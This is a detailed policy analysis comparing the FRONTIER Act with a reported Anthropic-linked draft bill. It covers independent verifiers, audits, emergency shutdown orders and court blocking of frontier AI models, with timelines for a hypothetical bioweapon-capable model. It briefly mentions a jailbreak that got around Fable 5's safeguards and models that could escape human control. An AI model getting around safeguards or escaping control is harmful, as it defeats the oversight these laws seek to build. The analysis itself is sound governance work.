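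### The yearly compliance audit

The first audit would be due by the same deadline as the developer's first framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence," including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but not a license. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but could not tie the payment or its size to the findings.

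The developer must provide the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

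An audit like this can only be as demanding as the framework it checks. The federal minimum requirements for frameworks would help, but section 3 does not instruct the Under Secretary to set standards for the auditors. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause uses almost the same words as Illinois's law, which relies on "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards. In July, Bullock criticized the Illinois terms as too vague to guarantee a working audit system, especially when the state has no explicit power to define them.

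### How an IVO would get and lose its license

The Act gives much more detail on IVOs. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the Act's passage to issue licensing rules. An applicant would then submit a plan that sets out:

- the tests, measurements and methods it would use to judge a developer's precautions
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as the technology changes
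- any subcontractors it would use, for whose work it would remain responsible
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find that every part of the applicant's plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models the IVO assesses meet the Act's benchmark for acceptable risk. This second requirement is strange because an assessor can inspect and recommend but cannot make anyone else's model safe. Read literally, it might exclude every applicant, but an Under Secretary who wanted the system to work would probably accept a plan that gave reasonable confidence that the models would meet the benchmark.

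The licensing rules must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources. Section 5 does not specify who pays an IVO, though it requires the developer to "retain" one, which normally means paying it. It also omits the ban on payment tied to results that applies to compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would have to add that ban by regulation.

It would be hard for IVOs to stay independent because only a handful of companies are likely to be in the top tier. An IVO with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. The Act does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs and on threats to their independence.

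The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that impairs its work, or if it loses its independence. Obsolete methods and breaches of its duties under section 5 are also grounds for revocation. An IVO can also lose its license if models it verified fail to meet the benchmark, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models fell short because the developer didn't make them.

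This last ground gives an IVO a strong reason to be strict, which counters the temptation to please a client. It could also encourage an IVO to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

A license would give an IVO broad immunity from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk from a model caused losses, nobody could sue the IVO that had assessed the model, except over death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The claimant would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its duties under section 5 and Commerce's rules would be immune even then. The exception does not cover property, so a bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied about the model.

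There is a reasonable case for some immunity, since few firms would assess frontier models if one disaster could bankrupt them. But section 5 sets fines only for developers, so the threat of losing the license would have to be the main incentive for IVOs to be honest.

### From assessment to response

An IVO would assess both the models a developer releases and those it uses only internally. It could ask for unredacted documents and for access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

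The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to press for changes before the government sees the findings. If a report arrived on 1 March, the deadlines would be:

- **15 March (14 days):** the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
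- **22 March (7 more days):** the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- **31 March (30 days after the report):** the developer sends the Under Secretary the key findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Act has a faster process for when an IVO learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has shown a new ability. The IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion on it.

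The Under Secretary can also require an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, check on corrections or follow up on an incident. If an IVO determines that a model falls short of the benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must within 72 hours refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consider an emergency order.

### How much risk is acceptable?

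IVOs would apply a benchmark called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer meets it if its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO must consider both the probability and the size of the benefits and risks.

The Act gives no formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, the model passes when

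*B* > *p* × *H*.

A model with an expected benefit of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion would pass easily, because its expected harm is $10 billion. It would fail only if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%.

Many people would find a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe unacceptable whatever the benefits. The benchmark has no upper limit on risk, so it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It also compares total benefits with total risk, regardless of whether the developer could cheaply reduce the risk further. In the example, a $10 million safeguard that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. The benchmark would not require it, because the model already passes.

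The calculation would also be very uncertain, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the developer would supply much of the evidence about benefits. The definition does not specify whether the company's own profits count as a benefit. A cautious IVO could still rely on the word "ensure" to demand a wide margin when the estimates are poor, and the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for how IVOs make those estimates.

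Mowshowitz objects to this kind of balancing in his discussion of the blocking power in Anthropic's draft. He argues that weighing harms against benefits suits ordinary dangers such as chemical hazards, but that mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, including a permanent loss of control over the future. His objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's benchmark. An expected-value calculation can account for such an outcome only if the IVO assigns it an enormous negative value, and the Act does not require it to.

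Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the general approach of using licensed assessors rather than writing detailed technical standards into law, because assessors can adapt as models and best practices change. That is a good reason for Congress to let IVOs choose test methods, but not to let them decide how much catastrophic risk the public must accept.

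### Would a developer have to fix the problems?

Section 5 does not directly require a developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends. The developer must only describe what it has done or intends to do about them, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to submit that description. It could meet the deadline by stating that it intends to do nothing, though its IVO would presumably then issue a damning opinion.

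The clause on revoking licenses supports this reading. It protects an IVO when a developer fails to make recommended corrections, so the drafters evidently foresaw such failures, but they did not list them among the violations that carry penalties.

Commerce might be able to fill the gap. Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to write "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." This could mean corrective action by developers, but only IVOs hold licenses, so a developer could argue that the whole phrase applies only to IVOs. The Under Secretary might instead use the minimum requirements for frameworks to make developers promise to follow an IVO's recommendations, since a developer that breaks its own framework violates section 4.

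Bullock identified the same weakness in the June discussion draft. He thought the agency might piece together a solution from its rulemaking power, but warned that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. He wanted a clear duty in the statute. Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix this in a later draft, but the bill as introduced does not include that duty.

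Developers would still face some pressure to act. Publishing the report could embarrass a company, although redactions might hide the worst parts. A developer that promised a correction it did not intend to make could face a penalty for misrepresentation, and the IVO would have to report a promise that turned out to be false. In an emergency, the Secretary could restrict the model. The gap matters most when a weakness is serious but not yet an emergency, because that is when it would be easiest to correct.

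### Registered evaluators in Anthropic's draft

Press accounts give a reasonable outline of the corresponding system in Anthropic's draft. The most detailed is *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), which is based on a 37-page copy that circulated online. Anthropic's name never appears in the copy, and Rijo treats it as unverified, but its main provisions match accounts of the text Politico obtained. The copy is unfinished, with penalty amounts and some time limits in brackets or left blank.

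The evaluators in Anthropic's draft would assess models every 180 days, almost exactly the FRONTIER Act's minimum for IVOs. They would register with Commerce and, according to Hashim, could certify themselves, which apparently means vouching for their own fitness to do the work. A lab could pay its evaluator if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

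According to Bot Mutiny, an evaluator has 72 hours after completing its assessment to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to Commerce, whereas an IVO has 72 hours after determining that the danger exists. An evaluator that discovered a dangerous ability in the first week of a two-month assessment might therefore not have to report it for another seven weeks. The drafters probably did not intend this and could easily fix it.

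| | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO | Anthropic's draft: registered evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the company follow its framework? | Are its precautions adequate? | Do its models and practices pose catastrophic risks? |
| Permission to work | None needed | Commerce license | Registration and self-certification |
| Payment | By the developer, not tied to results | Details left to Commerce's rules | Developer may pay, not tied to results |
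| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Imminent danger | No specific duty to report | Refer within 72 hours of determining it | Report within 72 hours of completing the assessment |

Anthropic's draft could bring this deeper kind of evaluation to more companies. Rijo reports that the draft has a threshold of 10^25 operations and a $500 million revenue test, which match figures in the June framework. If the evaluation duty applies to every company that meets these tests, it would cover one that earns $1 billion a year and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act would not cover that company. Even if the model were above 10^26 operations, the company's revenue over three years would be $3 billion, too little for the top tier, so it would need a compliance audit at most.

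### Would evaluators compete to be lenient?

Bullock argues that under Anthropic's draft, developers would choose their own evaluators and would naturally prefer ones that are cheap, quick and unlikely to cause trouble. An evaluator that spent months looking for hidden dangers would cost more and might lose the client to a less thorough competitor. Hashim quotes Bullock as saying that, with no minimum standard, evaluators would "inevitably" compete for business by continuing to lower their demands.

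The condition on payment would stop a developer from paying extra for a favorable report, but the developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that wants to keep its client would therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

In his July article, Bullock argued from incentives and offered no evidence from other industries, but two well-known cases support his basic concern. Publicly traded US companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also approving its accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many that later failed.

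These cases offer less support for licensing as the remedy. Andersen's accountants held state licenses, and the federal securities regulator had formally recognized the main rating agencies. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect auditors' work and discipline them, and it limited the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The FRONTIER Act does something roughly similar by giving the Under Secretary the power to have an IVO's findings reproduced and the duty to revoke licenses. Licensing would give the public little protection if the Commerce Department never used those powers.

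"Inevitably" is too strong, because some AI companies would pay for an evaluator with a reputation for being demanding, to reassure customers, investors or insurers. The companies that most need a strict evaluator, though, would be the least likely to choose one. Reputation also works only if outsiders can eventually tell good evaluations from bad ones. Enron's investors learned the truth when the company ran out of money, but an AI evaluator could miss serious dangers for years without anyone noticing, because catastrophes are rare and the methods for testing models are still immature.

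Fathom, an organization that backs independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers." If a license guaranteed a minimum standard, IVOs might compete more on skill and speed than on leniency. They would still need developers to hire them, so the pressure to be lenient would weaken but not disappear.

Bullock's argument also applies to the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors, who need no license and work for the developer on nearly the same payment terms as Anthropic's evaluators. For companies in the large tier, which would have no IVO, Anthropic's draft might be stronger. Its evaluators would be no less independent than the FRONTIER Act's auditors, and they would examine the danger as well as the company's practices. Licensing gives the FRONTIER Act a clear advantage only for the very largest developers, though they are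 the most likely to build the most dangerous models.

A weak evaluator could also undermine enforcement under Anthropic's draft. Mowshowitz points out that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. If the evaluator missed a danger, Commerce might have no evidence to take to court.

### Standards without a license

In its June framework, Anthropic asked for more than the draft appears to provide. It recommended that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough funding and access to models. It also wanted each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the company's evaluations and risk reports. According to Hashim, the draft would never allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators, so it is unclear who would decide what "qualified" means.

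In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced on 20 October, Cimino said Anthropic wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators, but did not propose a federal license. A state role would partly answer Bullock, because if California required evaluators of companies based there to meet a high standard, the evaluators would have less room to compete by lowering their demands. However, Stanciuc reports that the draft would override state laws on third-party evaluation, so Anthropic would have to change the text to give states that role. Different states might also set conflicting standards for the same evaluation.

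### The risks of licensing

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and another six months to approve an applicant, the duty to hire an IVO would begin about two years after the Act passed. But the Act sets no deadline for the first license, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed no one. Evaluators who only had to register could probably start much sooner.

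The new office could well face delays because it would have so much to do. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists the office's duties, which include writing the licensing rules, setting minimum requirements for frameworks and building confidential systems for incident reports. Most of this work would be due in the same 180 days. Bullock's doubts about whether the Commerce Department would treat AI safety as a priority also apply here, because a department with little interest in it could stall the whole system by approving nobody.

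Licensing could also give politicians influence over the assessors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would decide which organizations could judge the country's largest AI companies. IVOs must be independent of the AI industry, but the Act has no comparable requirement that they be independent of the government. An administration that wanted to punish a company could license only assessors hostile to it, or threaten the license of one that had found its models safe. The written grounds for granting and revoking licenses would limit this. Expert panels could also advise on individual decisions, but the Under Secretary would not have to follow their advice.

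Congress could reduce the risk of delay without giving up licensing by setting a deadline for the first licenses and letting registered evaluators assess very large developers until IVOs were ready. Those developers would then have some outside scrutiny from the start, even if the department failed to act.

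## How could the government stop a dangerous model under each bill?

Under both bills, outside assessors are expected to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act would then let the Secretary of Commerce order the developer to stop the model at once, though the developer could challenge the order in court later. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge before the developer had to stop anything.

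### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order can cover the developer's work on the model, its release to customers and its use inside the company. The section has no start date of its own, so the power would apparently take effect as soon as the Act became law, even if the department took years to license an IVO. The Secretary could act without a referral from an IVO, for example on an incident report or on intelligence about a planned attack.

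The Secretary could issue an order narrower than a full shutdown, such as one that cuts off certain customers, forbids certain uses, or suspends the model until the developer restores a particular safeguard. In practice, a partial order can still shut off the model for everyone. The export controls of June 2026 covered only people who were not US persons, but Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* explains that Anthropic had no way to check which users those were. An emergency order limited to foreign users could cut off all users for the same reason.

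The Secretary must start with a provisional order. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer, and lasts at most 45 days. Normally the Secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Act doesn't specify how long the developer gets. If the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close to wait, the order can come first, but the developer must get its chance promptly afterward.

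To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security at each stage but doesn't need that official's agreement.

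Congress would receive a copy of any order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary, but not provisional ones. The public might therefore not learn for weeks why a model had become unavailable.

### Hearings, courts and penalties

A developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules on suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court adopted that meaning, the Secretary would not have to show that the danger more likely than not exists. The Secretary, who issues the order, can also choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

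No court can review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final order, although a developer can still argue that the Act is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer might lose 45 days of business without a judge examining the reasons for the order. The Act forbids a second provisional order of the same kind unless the facts are materially different.

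After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the lawsuit does not by itself suspend the order. The judge can pause or overturn the order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the order stands if the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision reasonably, even if the judge would have decided differently.

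Courts would defer less to the Secretary on what the Act means, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret statutes themselves. A judge would decide whether a dangerous model that no known attacker is using poses a "present or impending" risk.

An emergency order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs. This includes models below the compute threshold, so a developer could not avoid an order by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop a rival that had copied the model's abilities on its own.

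Anyone who violates an order binding them faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so a company could pay one maximum penalty every day and still take in more than it paid. The other sanctions matter more. The US Attorney General could obtain a court order requiring compliance without having to prove irreparable harm, as is usually required, and an executive who willfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

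### Blocking orders under Anthropic's draft

The same court would have a much larger role under Anthropic's draft. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge there could suspend a model at Commerce's request. Hashim reports that Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

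Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge would review whether the Secretary's conclusion was reasonable, while under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to reach their own. That could mean deciding whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. The developer's experts would probably know the model better than any witness the government could call.

A judge would not have to defer to an independent evaluator but could still find its evidence convincing. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino said the company wants Commerce to go to court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment." It is less clear whether Commerce could go to court without such an assessment, for example if the warning came from an employee.

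It is unclear what standard of proof the draft sets, if any. If it sets none, a judge would probably use the normal standard in federal civil cases, that a claim must be more likely true than not. Commerce would then have to show that an imminent risk probably existed, which is easier than showing that an attack would probably happen. A stricter standard, such as "clear and convincing" evidence, would make the power much harder to use, because evidence about a new model's dangers is rarely that strong.

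In the unverified copy that Rijo examined, which is the best evidence on time limits, a suspension lasts for an initial 45 days. "Initial" suggests that the court could extend it, but the conditions are unclear. It is also unclear whether the judge has a deadline to rule on the petition, which could matter more than the length of the suspension.

It is also unclear whether Commerce could get temporary relief while the case was pending. Federal courts can ordinarily grant it. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes within hours, without hearing from the other side if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. An order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Commerce could probably use these rules unless Anthropic's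 draft replaces them with its own procedure.

Cimino acknowledged critics' complaint that the wording "places too high a burden of proof on Commerce." He said the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should apply "a meaningful standard," but that the standard can't be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed. He did not propose new wording. Anthropic still supports going through a court. In late October, it told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

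### A biological weapons case, day by day

Suppose a very large developer has released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An outside assessor finds that the model gives beginners real help in making a biological weapon, including steps they could not find elsewhere, and that simple tricks get around its safeguards. An attack could kill thousands of people. The developer disputes the finding and keeps the model available.

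The finding seems to fit both bills. The FRONTIER Act lists help with a biological weapon that is not publicly available. Bot Mutiny quotes the trigger in Anthropic's draft as "the creation or release of a biological weapon," which does not appear to require that the model make the weapon itself. It would be harder to settle whether the risk is "imminent," since nobody knows of a planned attack. We assume here that the Secretary and the judge both accept that it is.

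The bills don't specify every date, so the table below relies on three guesses: that the Secretary takes one day to issue an order, Commerce takes a week to prepare its petition, and the judge takes three weeks to hear evidence and rule.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO determines that the risk is imminent | The evaluator completes its assessment and finds the same risk |
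| 3 | Deadline for the IVO to refer the matter to the Secretary | Deadline for the evaluator to report to Commerce |
| 4 | The Secretary serves a provisional order without notice, and **the model stops** | Commerce is preparing its case |
| 10 | The model is off | Commerce petitions the court, and the model stays available |
| 14 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | The case continues |
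| 31 | The model is off | The judge grants a blocking order, and **the model stops** |
| 44 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after a hearing requested on day 14 | The model is off |
| 48 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can sue | The model is off |
| 76 | The model is off | The initial 45 days end |
| 138 | The final order ends unless the Secretary renews it | Depends on any extension |

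Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the model stops on day 4. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge's order stops it on day 31. If the judge granted a temporary restraining order the day after Commerce filed, the model would stop on day 11, cutting the gap between the bills from 27 days to 7. Much of the dispute over speed therefore depends on whether the draft allows temporary relief, which Anthropic could settle by adding a sentence.

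The draft's 72-hour reporting period could add to the delay because it starts only when the assessment is complete. If the evaluator discovered the danger a month before finishing, the whole schedule could run a month later.

The developer could withdraw the model or repair its safeguards on day 0, sooner than either bill requires. Most companies would probably do something, if only to avoid blame for an attack. The government's powers matter most when the developer thinks the assessor is wrong or fears losing customers to a competitor whose model stays available.

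### Who would bear the cost of a mistake?

Suppose the assessor was wrong because the supposedly secret steps had been in a textbook for years. The FRONTIER Act excludes risk from information already available elsewhere, so the order would have no valid basis. If the developer requested a hearing on day 5, the Secretary would have until day 35 to agree. At $27 million a day, the developer would have lost about $850 million in revenue by then. Customers would also have lost the service, and section 8 provides no compensation for anyone.

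Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could produce the textbook in court and keep the model running, although a temporary order might still stop the model for some days. The mistake would cost the developer mainly legal fees.

If the assessor was right, the public would face the danger for four days after the finding under the FRONTIER Act, and for 31 days under the draft without temporary relief. During that time, someone might obtain instructions from the model that a later order could not take back.

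Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. It is unclear whether Anthropic's draft has a similar procedure.

### What the judge would have to weigh

Under Anthropic's draft, the judge must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

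Anthropic could reply that the judge would already know about this harm, because Commerce has to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss to get an order. It could add that a sensible judge would not ignore thousands of possible deaths because another clause mentions the developer's revenue.

Calvin's objection is still a good one. A federal judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case ends, normally considers the harm to both sides and the public interest. A statute that names only the harm from granting the order is less balanced than that test. The developer's lawyers could argue that Congress deliberately left out the harm from denying the order, perhaps because it assumed that the casualty threshold already covered that harm.

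This would matter most in close cases. Suppose hospitals in several states use the biological weapons model to read scans, and Commerce's evidence of danger is good but incomplete. The judge would have express instructions to consider patients who might be diagnosed late, but nothing quoted from the draft gives similar weight to people who might die in an attack. Anthropic could answer this objection by adding the harm of *not* blocking the model to the list.

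The FRONTIER Act may go too far the other way, because section 8 does not require the Secretary to consider the harm an emergency order could cause. The Secretary could reduce harm to the hospitals by exempting them, but doesn't have to.

### The comparison with workplaces and chemicals

Cimino defended the court route by citing existing law, saying judges should be able to act as fast on an AI emergency as they now can on urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals. Both examples come from statutes passed in the 1970s, and the comparison is partly right.

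Under Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor needs a federal district court order to stop a workplace danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before normal enforcement could remove it. An inspector who finds workers in an unsupported trench can warn everyone and recommend going to court but cannot close the site. Under Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must also go to a federal court when a chemical is imminently hazardous. Cimino is therefore right that the government sometimes needs a judge even in an emergency.

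The details of these statutes are much less helpful to Anthropic's draft:

- **Temporary relief:** Section 13 expressly allows a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer, for up to five days. Section 7 expressly allows temporary as well as permanent relief.
- **Amount of harm:** The likely death of one worker is enough under section 13. Section 7 requires a risk of serious or widespread injury but gives no number of victims.
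- **Cost to the business:** Section 13 does not tell the judge to consider the employer's losses. Section 7 defines an imminent hazard "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors."
- **Failure to act:** If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers at risk can sue to force the issue. Section 7 requires the EPA to sue over an imminently hazardous chemical unless it has already put an emergency rule into effect.

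The rule on costs is nearly the opposite of the clause Calvin criticizes in Anthropic's draft, which would require a judge to take the developer's losses into account. A chemical company cannot use the expense of a ban to argue that its product is not an imminent hazard.

The FRONTIER Act also has a gap because it does not require the Secretary to act. Under Section 8, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and nobody outside the government can force the Secretary to do so. An IVO could refer the biological weapons case within an hour, and the Secretary could still do nothing. The reported parts of Anthropic's draft do not include a duty to act either.

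Workplace safety law also contains an example that favors the FRONTIER Act. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must immediately order people out of the affected area, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterward. Congress has evidently been willing to let officials act without first going to a judge when delay could kill people.

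### Should the model stop before the argument?

Mowshowitz rejects Cimino's comparison altogether, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He adds that even section 13 lets the government get an order without notice. He wants the rule for AI to be "take it down first and we argue about it later."

He also points out that the government already did this to Anthropic in June. According to The News International, the company lost access to two models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted its export controls. Hyperdimensional complained that the government had published no text or policy that anyone could analyze. Mowshowitz thinks a formal power that could be quickly challenged in court would be much better than another improvised shutdown.

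A rough calculation shows when he is right. Let *p* be the chance that the assessor's finding is correct, *q* the chance of a catastrophe on any one day if it is, *H* the harm the catastrophe would do, and *L* the daily loss to the developer and its customers from stopping the model. Stopping the model before a hearing is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *L*.

Suppose the finding has a 50% chance of being correct and a shutdown costs $100 million a day. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, stopping first makes sense when the daily chance of catastrophe, assuming the finding is correct, is above 1 in 5,000. If it would do only $1 billion of harm, around the minimum in both bills, that chance would have to be above 1 in 5.

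Mowshowitz's rule is therefore convincing for a model that could help start a pandemic or permanently escape human control, but much less so for one that might cause a billion-dollar cyberattack at some unknown time. Both bills treat these cases alike once the harm passes the threshold. Officials would also have to guess *p* and *q* in an emergency, and an official who expected to be blamed for an attack would tend to guess high.

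The calculation also leaves out deliberate abuse, which is Cimino's main reason for wanting a judge involved. Mowshowitz also worries about abuse, especially that officials might use the threat of a shutdown to control a company. But he thinks Anthropic's draft gives too much weight to the company's business interests.

Congress could combine the two approaches. Commerce could stop a model on its own authority for seven days, and the model would then return unless a judge extended the order. In the biological weapons case, the model would still stop on day 4, but the developer would reach a judge by day 11. Under the FRONTIER Act as written, the developer might wait until day 48 just to file its lawsuit. A week might be too short for a full trial, but a judge could decide in that time whether the evidence justified keeping the model offline until trial.

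### A grave danger that is not yet imminent

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of its next model in six months, so anyone can download and run it. An outside assessor tests an early version and finds that it can guide a beginner through most of the steps in making a dangerous virus, but not the hardest one. The assessor expects the finished model to manage that step too.

The Secretary probably couldn't issue an emergency order yet, because the early version of the model can't provide the crucial help and the finished version doesn't exist. A government lawyer could argue that training the model is itself a "present" risk, since the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes development. But a court would be reluctant to accept that argument, because if any foreseeable disaster counted as present, the word "imminent" would mean almost nothing. Commerce would have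 an even weaker case under Anthropic's draft, since the reported trigger requires the risk to be both foreseeable and imminent.

The assessor could warn the company, but the FRONTIER Act might not require the company to follow an IVO's recommendations. Anthropic's draft would reportedly not let Commerce decide what counts as a safe model. For most of the six months, the government could know about the danger but have no clear way to make the company change its plans.

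The bills would differ again shortly before publication. Once the company had finished the model and set a date, the risk would be impending, and the Secretary could serve an emergency order the same day. Under the other bill, Commerce would have to prepare a petition and win at least a temporary order before that date. If the company published early and without warning, neither power would work, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An emergency order would bind those people only if they were knowingly acting with the developer.

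The workplace and chemical statutes suggest a better definition of "imminent," because under both, whether a danger is imminent depends on how long slower remedies would take. Under section 7 of the chemical statute, a risk is imminent if the injury is likely to happen before a final EPA rule could protect people, which could take years. A similar definition for AI would cover a danger six months away if no other part of the law could prevent it in time.

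That would make either power much broader, and the reasons for acting without a hearing would not apply to a danger six months away. Congress could therefore allow a stop without notice only when harm might come within days, and require a full hearing before any order against a slower danger. In this case, the developer and the government would have months to argue about the evidence before the developer published anything.

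## Would Anthropic's draft make a model harder to block than it is today?

A court process that takes weeks may not be an improvement if someone can already stop a model, as Nathan Calvin of Encode argues. Hashim quotes him as writing that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to obtain a court order that stops or limits work on a frontier model. Hashim claims that the draft "arguably" makes it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. That claim would also cover an order from a government department, while Calvin's covers only court orders.

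Both versions depend on three premises:

1. Somebody can legally stop a dangerous model today.
2. The draft would take away some of that power.
3. The blocking order that the draft adds would not make up for the loss.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Mowshowitz supports the first premise with what happened to Anthropic's own models in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. Soon afterward, officials learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed only a few minor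 software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company had to block every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

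On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House wrote to Commerce asking for the legal basis of its action, the evidence behind it and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the signers, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. The Act would require every emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it, so the June episode may well have shaped the bill.

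A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. On 26 June, Secretary Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right to adjust the restrictions. He withdrew all the restrictions on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

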